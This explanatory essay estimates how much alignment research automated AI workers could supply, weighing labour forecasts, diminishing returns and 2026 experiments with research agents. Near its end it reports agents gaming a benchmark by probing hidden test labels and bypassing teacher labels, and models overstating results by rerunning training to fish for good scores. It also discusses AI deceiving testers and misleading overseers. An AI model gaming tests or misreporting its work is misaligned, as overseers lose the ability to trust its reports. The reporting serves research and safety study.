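Greenblatt held the AI's ability fixed for the calculation, which he knew was unrealistic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), his median estimate was four or five years of AI progress in the first year after AI takes over all AI research, which he expects around 2030 or 2031. At that pace, AI systems would make at least two years' worth of progress during the six months of the estimate. If they became as productive as copies running five times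 faster, two further months would supply about 417,000 more researcher-years. Greenblatt pointed out that the extra labour counts only if the newer systems stay as well aligned as the old ones, and much of the labour is presumably meant for keeping them aligned.

The company would use the other 80% of its resources to make AI more capable. On Greenblatt's unrounded inputs, capabilities research would receive 1.2 million researcher-years in the same six months, four times as much as alignment. The MIRI member rejected Carlsmith's idea that safety research has its own feedback loop, because they saw no reason to think that AI would help safety research as much as capabilities research, or that safety had less work to do. So 417 field-years could still be too few if the systems that need aligning improve fast enough.

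Defenders of the essay also argued that more labour can't remove one problem. Researchers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time on systems strong enough to do so. A critic of the essay replied that this difference isn't a strong argument by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that one has to show why this particular difference matters. He agreed that it would matter if the AI was acting against its testers, because it could then hide a problem until it was able to succeed. In that case, another 100,000 researcher-years of tests on weak systems might add very little.

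*The Problem* makes a bolder compression claim, in which a superintelligence achieves "an additional two hundred years of scientific progress" every week. That is about 10,400 times human speed, or 200 researcher-years a week if the comparison is with one scientist and 120,000 if it is with a field of 600. One commenter called the passage nonsense, arguing that scientific progress is uneven and depends on which discoveries come first. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any claim that converts years of work into years of progress.

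### Estimating a workforce from computing power

Greenblatt doesn't explain in the comment where the 3 million comes from. The usual way to get such a number is to estimate how many tokens a company's computers can generate in a day, then divide by the number that correspond to one person's working day. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did this for a single company. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. For the working day, they used a set of AI research tasks on which models had written an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

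10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million because it allows for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per researcher-day. It also assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Nobody knows whether that is true, because no such system existed when the estimate was written.

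The division gives researcher-days per calendar day. The baseline's working year has only about 200 days, so 20 million such workers, working every day, would supply about 36 million researcher-years in a year. The figures below omit this factor of 1.8 because it is too small to matter beside a tenfold error.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which shows how much the result depends on each step. Epoch AI made two estimates of the daily supply of tokens. OpenAI's computers for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens. ChatGPT's estimated 4 billion daily messages, plus use by other software, suggested around 20 trillion. Combining the estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

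Converting tokens to people was much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies nearly 80 million workers. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

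The second conversion seems better for research because it starts from finished tasks, whereas counting thoughts assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. Chan and colleagues used the number of tokens in an eight-hour run, a measure that falls between the two. It shows how much a model writes in that time, but not whether a person would have achieved more.

Older estimates compared computers with the brain instead. If a brain performs about a million billion operations per second, the same OpenAI computers could run about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large. Either way, the choice of method changes the answer far more than any plausible correction to McAleese's headcount would.

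Epoch AI warned that its 7 million digital workers can't do the jobs of 7 million people, because they match people only on tasks that AI can already perform. If AI could do half the tasks in alignment research and humans had to do the rest, the human half would soon limit the pace of the research, however many digital workers a company had.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and that planned computing capacity could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The number of human alignment researchers grows by perhaps a quarter a year, so an accurate claim about AI labour could be several times too low a year later.

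### From 100 million workers to 20,000

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt worked through a token estimate of this kind and then cut it sharply. He started from the computing power he expected a leading company to have around 2029 or 2030, which might do the work of 100 million people if it ran day and night.

| Step | Human-equivalent workers |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens converted into human labour | 100 million |
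| Allow for extra computing per task to reach the required ability (divide by 10) | 10 million |
| Allow for more computing to match the best researchers (divide by 10) | 1 million |
| Run each copy about 50 times faster (divide by 50) | 20,000 copies |

Greenblatt called his estimates "kind of trashy", and both tenfold cuts are plainly round guesses. But they account for a real constraint. A company can often get better answers from a model by letting it think for longer or try many times, but each worker then uses more of the available computing power. The second cut raises the workers from the level of ordinary researchers to that of Alec Radford, whom Greenblatt named as a researcher behind many of the most important advances in AI. Without that cut, the company would have 10 million workers of lower quality, which may be the fairer number to compare with a headcount of ordinary researchers.

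The speed comes from four factors. Greenblatt thought the copies might work 5 times as fast as a person at any given moment, and gain another factor of 3 by never stopping. Handing easy subtasks to smaller, quicker models could double the speed, because one model can pass its whole context to another, which a person can't do with a colleague. Better coordination could double it again. The product is 60, and 80,000 Hours summarised the result as 20,000 top researchers who each work 50 times faster than humans.

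The factor of 3 is lower than the 5.5 that the baseline's working year would give. Greenblatt was comparing AI with the most driven researchers at AI companies, so 3 is probably right for those researchers.

Speed mostly doesn't add to the total, because Greenblatt said that the first three factors, which multiply to 30, reduce the number of copies a company can run. With only the first two, a company would have about 67,000 copies at 15 times human speed and still get 1 million researcher-years a year, but each copy would do seven and a half years of thinking in six months instead of 25. Better coordination should add to the total, because colleagues who waste less of each other's time get more done with the same computing power. If that doubling doesn't reduce the number of copies, dividing by the full 50 is slightly too pessimistic.

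The interview therefore implies 1 million researcher-years per year, a third of the figure in Greenblatt's later comment. He didn't explain the increase, but he described the error bars on the later figure as very wide, and a threefold difference is small for estimates like these.

### The share that goes to alignment

A forecast of AI labour can't be turned into an estimate of alignment work until someone assumes a share, because an AI company with millions of digital workers would have many uses for them. The 20% in Greenblatt's comment was part of a scenario that he thought would probably turn out fine, not a prediction of what a company would choose. Earlier, he had suggested that a company would divide its computing power for algorithmic research, using about a fifth to run AI workers and the rest for experiments. That fifth helps determine the total number of AI workers, while the 20%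 is the share of those workers who do alignment research.

This table shows the field-years of alignment research that different workforces would supply in six months, against the baseline of 600.

| Total AI workforce | Origin of the figure | 1% on alignment | 20% on alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Comparison with the brain | 0.8 | 17 |
| 1 million | Greenblatt's interview | 8 | 167 |
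| 2 million | 5 million tokens per researcher-day | 17 | 333 |
| 3 million | Greenblatt's comment, unrounded | 25 | 500 |
| 7 million | Median of Epoch AI's token estimate | 58 | 1,167 |
| 20 million | 500,000 tokens per researcher-day | 167 | 3,333 |
| 200 million | 50,000 tokens per researcher-day | 1,667 | 33,333 |

If 1% of 20 million AI researchers worked on alignment, they would do the work of 200,000 people and match everything the human field had done by September 2025 in less than six days. If 20% did, the 4 million would need about seven hours.

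There is little evidence on what share of AI labour would go to safety. Olson's count put 3.4% of staff at four AI companies on safety, under a broad definition. If a company divided its AI labour the same way, Greenblatt's 3 million workers would supply 51,000 researcher-years of safety work in six months, or 85 field-years. But staff numbers may be a poor guide, because a company could move AI workers between subjects much faster than it could retrain a chip designer as an alignment researcher. It could therefore raise the safety share quickly in an emergency, and cut it just as quickly when a competitor got ahead. The MIRI member thought companies had incentives to favour capabilities work, and that these would be very hard to change.

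Making "decades in months" true would often take only a small share of the AI workforce. Doing twenty years of work by 600 people in six months takes 24,000 AI workers at human speed. That is 0.12% of 20 million workers, 0.8% of 3 million, and 6% of the 400,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The share is large only under the brain comparison, at 24%. If AI systems ever reach expert level at anything like today's running costs, it would be easy to supply that much work. It is uncertain whether they will reach that level, whether people can trust the results, and how much progress the work would bring once researchers run short of good ideas or computing power.

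### "Millions of person-years"

Some claims give a total without any inputs. In the research project proposal *How promising is automating alignment research?*, Cirstea (2023) wrote that automation would probably lead to the equivalent of "millions of person-years" of alignment research, which AI could do within a couple of months.

The plural requires at least 2 million researcher-years. Doing that much work in two months would take 12 million AI workers at human speed, all working on alignment. If alignment received 20% of AI labour, the total workforce would have to be 60 million. That is within the range estimated by Chan and colleagues, which extends to 200 million, but it is three times their central figure. Greenblatt's 3 million workers would supply only 500,000 researcher-years in two months, even if the company gave up all other research.

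Two million researcher-years is 3,333 field-years at the baseline of 600 researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, another piece from 2023, put the number of alignment researchers at 300, which would make the same amount of work 6,667 field-years.

Cirstea added that this would be more than all the alignment research humans had done so far. Projecting McAleese's 2025 count backwards gives a total of about 1,700 to 2,200 researcher-years by November 2023, so 2 million would have been roughly a thousand times as much. Between 10,000 and 13,000 AI workers could have matched the human total in two months. Cirstea's argument that automation could outdo all past human work would therefore hold with only about a thousandth of the labour he predicted.

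### Which inputs drive the differences

Greenblatt's estimate of 1 million workers is a twentieth of Chan and colleagues' 20 million, although he assumed the larger computers of 2029 or 2030. The main reason is that he reduced his estimate twice to account for quality, dividing it by 100 in total. Chan and colleagues made no such reduction because they assumed that experts would need no more computing power than current models. Dividing their 20 million by 100 would leave 200,000 workers. In six months, they would supply 1.7 field-years of alignment research if 1% of them worked on it, and 33 if 20% did. Dividing by 100 is probably too harsh, since current models already spend much of their computing power on long reasoning, and the token count may include some of the extra computing power needed for quality.

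The number of tokens in a researcher-day matters just as much. It varies a hundredfold in the range that Chan and colleagues used, and about 33-fold between the extremes of Epoch AI's two conversions. If an agent needed 10 million tokens for a day's research, because it kept rereading its files or made many failed attempts, the estimate of 20 million workers would fall to 1 million. The supply of tokens is better known. Epoch AI's median was within a factor of two of Chan and colleagues' figure, and Google's reported 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025 was similar.

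Raising the share given to alignment from 1% to 20% multiplies the volume of alignment work by 20. A company will decide that share, so researchers can't discover it in advance, as they could the running cost of an expert-level AI. Differences in speed contribute almost nothing to the differences in volume between estimates. *AI 2027*, whose fictional company has hundreds of thousands of copies at about 50 times human speed, implies at least 10 million researcher-years a year. That is ten times the total from Greenblatt's interview, entirely because there are more copies.

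The size of the human field is the least uncertain input. Doubling the number of researchers from 600 to 1,200 would halve Greenblatt's 417 field-years, while lowering his 20% to 1% would reduce them to 21.

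## Why more researcher-years may not mean more progress

Greenblatt's 417 field-years are an amount of work. They equal 417 years of progress only if progress is proportional to researcher-years, so that a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Every conversion of AI labour into years of research progress depends on this assumption, which is probably false.

How much progress a given number of researcher-years produces depends partly on how the work is arranged. Greenblatt's 250,000 researcher-years could come from 500,000 AI workers running at human speed for six months, or from 10,000 running at 50 times human speed over the same period.

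### Duplicated work

A factory that doubles its staff, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Trammell points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing.

Growth economists describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda). If N researchers work on a subject, the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is 0.75 they are 68% faster, and when it is 0.5 they are only 41% faster. Measured against a human field of 600, N AI workers who work at human speed for T years produce

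field-years of progress = T × (N / 600)^λ.

Six months of work by 500,000 workers equals 417 field-years if λ is 1, about 78 if λ is 0.75, and about 14 if λ is 0.5.

The full rule has a second exponent. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in a form equivalent to

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × N^λ,

where A is the level of technology, θ is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. This second effect can be large. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up the famous doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

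The conversion into field-years doesn't depend on β. In this model, the level of technology depends only on N^λ added up over time, so a human field would run into the same increasingly hard problems over 78 years that the AI workers ran into over six months. But β does affect how much progress those years produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With those values, a tenfold increase in cumulative effort raises the level of technology only about 2.6 times.

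The 0.75 is an assumption that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* took from Bloom and colleagues, not a measurement. Estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and got an average of around 0.2, though estimates tended to be higher when the input was labour. They also found some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, half a million AI workers would produce less than two field-years of progress in six months. A λ of 0.2 seems too pessimistic, because it also implies that a field that lost nine tenths of its researchers would slow by only 37%, compared with 82% if λ were 0.75. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically after such a loss.

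Data on individual careers suggest something in the middle. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) covers three groups of 100 scientists, whose output rose less than proportionally with their number of collaborators, as that number to the power of 0.51 to 0.68. The paper attributes this to the cost of managing large groups. This effect is related but not the same, since it occurs within teams and doesn't include any duplication between them.

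The main contrary estimate comes from AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) fitted the rule to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged the results and got a λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, and half a million AI workers would produce about 6,100 field-years in six months.

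The 1.40 probably overstates the effect of adding researchers, because some of the progress came from growth in computing power. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers as a stand-in for research effort, and the computing power available for experiments was growing rapidly over the same period. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input at an AI company. In the simplest model with both inputs, adding researchers without adding computing power has only a third of the effect. That lowers the 1.40 to about 0.47 and the 6,100 field-years to about 12.

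Chan and colleagues also use these estimates to argue that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. That argument relies on a feedback loop in which better software provides more and better AI researchers. A better alignment method doesn't enlarge the workforce in the same way, although it might let a company use AI workers it wouldn't otherwise trust.

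None of these numbers was measured in alignment research. Erdil and colleagues explain why λ is hard to estimate even in fields with good data. Someone studying chess programs, for example, could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower group can grow much faster. The data often can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Alignment also lacks an agreed measure of output, so nobody could fit the rule to it. Values of 0.5 and 0.75 are reasonable for worked examples, but the true value could easily lie outside that range.

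Any fixed λ may also be wrong for such a large jump. Economists developed the rule for workforces that grow by a few percent a year, while 500,000 workers are 833 times the human baseline. Ho and Whitfill note that the rule puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing AI workforce might take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later workers with tasks that are harder to share. In one version of its model, progress rises only with the logarithm of the headcount. 500,000 workers would then be about twice as fast as 600, and would make about one field-year of progress in six months.

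Even a moderate λ changes the earlier comparisons a lot. Twenty field-years of progress in six months takes 24,000 AI workers if λ is 1, but about 82,000 if it is 0.75 and 960,000 if it is 0.5. A lower λ also raises the estimate of past progress, because a small field loses less to duplication. If the field grew by 21% a year, its whole history amounts to 5.2 field-years of progress when λ is 1 and 10.5 when it is 0.5. In six months, the 500,000 AI workers would therefore make about 80 times as much progress as the field has made so far if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5.

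Errors in the headcount, however, matter less. If the human field really has 1,200 people, the AI's contribution in field-years falls by half when λ is 1, but by only 29% when λ is 0.5.

AI workers may duplicate each other's work less than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code, experiment logs and results. He expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein could have. Further training could make the copies more varied, in time perhaps more so than a human team.

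Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), the paper behind his essay, he also suggests studying past improvements to a small language model. People could have discovered these improvements all at the same time if each works without the others, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination. He thinks the question "has barely been studied".

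### Fast workers instead of many

The 10,000 fast workers should duplicate less work than the 500,000 slow ones. Imagine a field in which everything happens 50 times faster, including the experiments. It would go through exactly the same discoveries and dead ends as before, in a fiftieth of the time. No one would duplicate any more work than before, since there would be no more people working at once. Speed therefore counts in full, and only the headcount loses value to duplication:

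field-years of progress = T × speed × (N / 600)^λ.

10,000 workers at 50 times human speed would produce 417 field-years in six months if λ is 1, about 206 if it is 0.75 and about 102 if it is 0.5. That is 2.7 times as much as 500,000 workers at human speed would produce in the same six months at λ = 0.75, and 7.1 times as much at λ = 0.5, although the amount of labour is the same.

This comparison gives another reason to distrust the estimate of 1.40. Any λ above 1 implies that the 500,000 slow workers would make more progress than the 10,000 fast ones. But a fast worker could do, one after another, whatever 50 slow workers do side by side, and would know the result of each task before starting the next.

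Knowing earlier results seems particularly valuable in safety research. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal essay by a member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives two examples where the order of the work matters. A model that realises it is being tested may fake good behaviour, so researchers should first find ways to detect or reduce that awareness and only then rely on alignment tests. A company that wants one AI system to monitor another needs evidence that the monitor is trustworthy before relying on the pair for further safety work. Having ten times as many workers doesn't let anyone do the second step before the first has succeeded, though faster workers would reach it sooner.

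### Waiting for experiments

The 206 and 102 field-years assume that experiments speed up along with the workers. If they don't, they soon take up most of the time. The relevant formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design and which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then

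total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / S).

Suppose a project takes a person 50 weeks, ten of which are spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten. A worker who is 50 times faster does the other 40 weeks of work in 0.8 weeks but still waits ten weeks for the runs. The project then takes 10.8 weeks, which is only about 4.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast workers, it would be only five times as fast.

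The workers can fill the time during runs with other projects, as people do, and still supply 250,000 researcher-years in six months. But each project moves only 4.6 times as fast as a human's, so the workforce resembles 108,000 workers at 4.6 times human speed, who would duplicate more work than the original 10,000.

| Arrangement over six months | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
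| 500,000 workers at human speed | 417 | 78 | 14 |
| 10,000 workers at 50× speed, no waiting | 417 | 206 | 102 |
| 10,000 workers at 50× speed, who do other projects during training runs | 417 | 114 | 31 |
| 10,000 workers at 50× speed, who sit idle during training runs | 39 | 19 | 9 |

*Field-years of progress against a human field of 600. In the last two rows, training runs take up a fifth of a human project's time.*

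The third row requires a lot of computing power. Each worker would have about eleven times as many projects under way as a person does, all with their own training runs, and the company would also need computers to run the workers themselves.

It is unclear how much a shortage of computing power would slow the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues take the limited data to mean that automated research could not set off an explosion in AI software if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

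*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard economic formula under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI workers would speed up AI software progress only about 30 times. If the same limit applied to alignment, six months could bring at most 15 years of progress, however many workers there were. The essay disputes the 30-times limit, and alignment research may need a different mix of labour and computing power.

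Fast AI workers would help most with theoretical work, because a proof or a philosophical argument needs no training runs. If runs take up 2% of a project's time instead of 20%, a worker who is 50 times faster finishes the project about 25 times faster. Chan and colleagues list other ways around the limit, including better extrapolation from small experiments, software that runs each experiment more efficiently, and lines of research that rely less on computing power.

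The longest waits are for new frontier models, which can take three months or more to train. At three months each, a researcher who has to train such a model from scratch to test an idea gets two attempts in six months. Many alignment methods apply only to the later stages of training, when a company adjusts an existing model, and researchers can repeat those stages much more often. How much these waits slow progress therefore depends on whether the important problems appear in existing models or only in the next generation.

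Waiting for people can also slow research. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Even an infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this puts companies under growing pressure to stop checking the work. For alignment research, the extra speed would not be worth losing those checks, since they are one of the main reasons to believe the results.

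Some of the work after a discovery is also slow. According to *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, improving physical security or changing a company's culture can take months or years. The essay also predicts that people will have limited time to choose between thousands of AI-written proposals, some of which the AI may have written to mislead them.

### Differences between researchers

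The baseline treats all researchers alike, but Greenblatt assumes top experts. So do Chan and colleagues, who write of a workforce equivalent to "at least millions of top human researchers".

Differences in researchers' productivity could matter as much as duplication. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 600 researchers produce half of the field's progress. Each of them then produces as much as five average researchers, or nine of the other 540. With λ at 1, 250,000 researcher-years of work would equal about 2,080 field-years if done by people like those 60, and about 230 if done by people like the other 540.

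No one has measured how much productivity varies among alignment researchers, but it seems to vary a lot among scientists in general. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) found a large skew in how productive researchers believed themselves to be. It attributes 46% of the variance in their output to differences in productivity. The figure would be 80% without a correction for the better resources that productive researchers tend to have.

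Multiplying a top expert's output by the number of AI copies could overstate what the copies would produce, because part of her output comes from the funding, equipment and time she attracts. Ten thousand copies of her would have to share one company's computers, and each might have much less to work with than she has now.

Adding researchers may not make up for a lack of ability. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill found very little data on whether making a researcher twice as smart is as good as having two of them. They add that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would arguably have had little effect on the world. If some alignment problems need an idea that only a few people could have, AI systems slightly less able than those people might never solve them, no matter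 how many copies a company ran. A few copies of a slightly more able system might succeed, and a figure in researcher-years would then greatly understate what they had done.

### Whether present research adds up

Some alignment researchers think that much of the field's current work has little to do with superintelligence. They believe people can't make a system much smarter than themselves safe until they understand far better how intelligence and goals work, and that many short machine-learning experiments won't provide that understanding. If they are right, 417 more years of the present research would do little to make such a system safe.

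They can point to worrying evidence from Pistillo and colleagues, who report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' normal models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a test can't tell the two apart, running it a million times adds very little. The report also quotes a leader at one of the AI companies admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

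Other researchers think ordinary experimental work helps even without a deep theory, because it can reduce the chance that the first AI systems able to do research will deceive their developers. Those systems could then help with the harder problems. For example, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts a lot of progress in monitoring from better execution, with almost no new insights.

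The essay also cites a useful piece of past work, a 2022 Anthropic paper on having language models write tests of other models' behaviour. The method is now the normal way to produce simple tests, and the author wants researchers to extend it to more complex ones, so here one piece of work does build on another. The author nevertheless expects AI systems as good as top researchers to make almost all of today's preparation for automated research obsolete. That preparation is useful because it gives people a head start of a few months or years, which lets them use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

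Critics ask why funders don't pay every available machine-learning researcher to work on alignment now, if large amounts of ordinary research would be enough. The usual answer is that much of the work requires experiments on more capable AI systems, and that money doesn't make the results easier to check. That is fair, but it means a researcher-year has no fixed value. A year spent studying a weak model in 2020 may have taught people less about dangerous systems than a year spent studying a much stronger model later.

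The practical view seems stronger for AI systems at around human level, because people can still study them directly and catch some of their mistakes. It is weaker for systems far beyond that level, where a method has to keep working in conditions that differ from those people tested it in.

The comparison also depends on what the researchers work on. If only a tenth of the present work is relevant to superintelligence, the relevant human field has 60 people rather than 600. An AI workforce that copied the field's current mix of projects would do 417 field-years of work, but nine tenths of it would be irrelevant. If all 500,000 workers chose relevant projects, they would make about 4,170 years' worth of relevant progress at λ = 1, or about 436 at λ = 0.75. But whoever directed them would need to know which tenth is relevant, and researchers don't agree on that.

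## How AI research work has compared with human researchers' work

Converting AI labour into field-years requires knowing how many human research hours one hour of AI work replaces. Token-based workforce estimates assume this number, but in 2026 several groups came closer to measuring it by giving AI agents research problems that people had also worked on. Agents did best when they could adapt known methods and test them quickly against a score. On problems that needed a new idea, or a judgement about what the evidence meant, their hours replaced few human hours or none.

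### Nine agents against two researchers

The experiment by Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and in the experiment a small, weak model takes the people's place. It labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn as much as it can from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

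PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's test score, "student" is the larger model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and 800 agent-hours. Anthropic gives the same figures in its announcement and puts the cost at about $18,000.

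The 800 agent-hours equal half a researcher-year under the baseline's 1,600-hour working year, or 0.4 under a 2,000-hour year. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a total of 112 hours. The agents worked about seven times as many hours and recovered about four times as much of the gap. The cost was probably similar. At $150 an hour, the rate a later Anthropic study paid its human researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing.

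There are several reasons not to believe the following estimate, which assumes that progress is proportional to hours. On that assumption, the two researchers would have needed about 470 hours to match the agents, so an agent-hour would be worth 0.6 human hours. At $22 per agent-hour, a company could then buy a field-year for about $36 million.

The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Nobody knows whether people would have reached 97%, or how long it would have taken them. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Their best method still worked on new data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but another leading method made performance on code worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training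 system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise.

The 800 hours also leave out human work the agents depended on. People chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

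People also had to catch the agents cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the larger model to ignore its teacher and pick that answer. Others worked out the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries but hadn't predicted any of the tricks.

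Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which made it unusually well suited to automation. A rate of progress measured on such a problem is likely to be far too high for the field as a whole, where researchers also have to decide what to measure.

### Tested methods against untested ideas

A larger comparison followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, a team of five agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), tested it on three to five tests, and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap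 it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

The 28 human participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the proposals.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours for a team of five |
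| Methods scored per behaviour | About 4 | About 150 |
| Feedback between attempts | None | Score after every attempt |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4, excluding GPUs |

On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. If that is clock time for a team of five agents, they worked a combined 32 hours per behaviour. The people worked at most 240 hours in total, or about 34 per behaviour. This suggests a ratio between human and agent work of roughly one to one in hours and about 40 to one in money.

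But the people had to get their ideas right without testing them, while the agents could discard a hundred failures. A training run took only half an hour, so a researcher with the same equipment could have tried several versions in a day. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and passed a check on its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

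Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The headline scores leave out a side effect of the agents' methods. The models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops might be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand.

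Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea performed about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. But the agents in all of these runs could draw on published human research, which seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although this compares only one run of each kind. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% followed one published approach. The value of an hour of this AI work therefore depends partly on the researcher-years people had already put in.

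The test closest to a company's real work used a current model to train a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best one brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for two and a half days, but the full training also has to deal with many behaviours that the audit doesn't cover.

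### Problems that need a new idea

Giving agents a score to improve isn't enough for them to do well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and an existing technique to improve on.

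GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. That improvement seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. It would be a mistake to count Sol's result as 15% of the human researchers' hours, because getting a small gain from known methods doesn't amount to doing part of the work of discovering a new one.

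Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research such an agent produces. The hours spent checking count against the AI's contribution, so an agent that finds nothing can have a negative exchange rate.

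Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique without mentioning it, but still didn't match the original. So the models may have failed partly because they had trouble carrying out an idea, as well as trouble coming up with one. This was only one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

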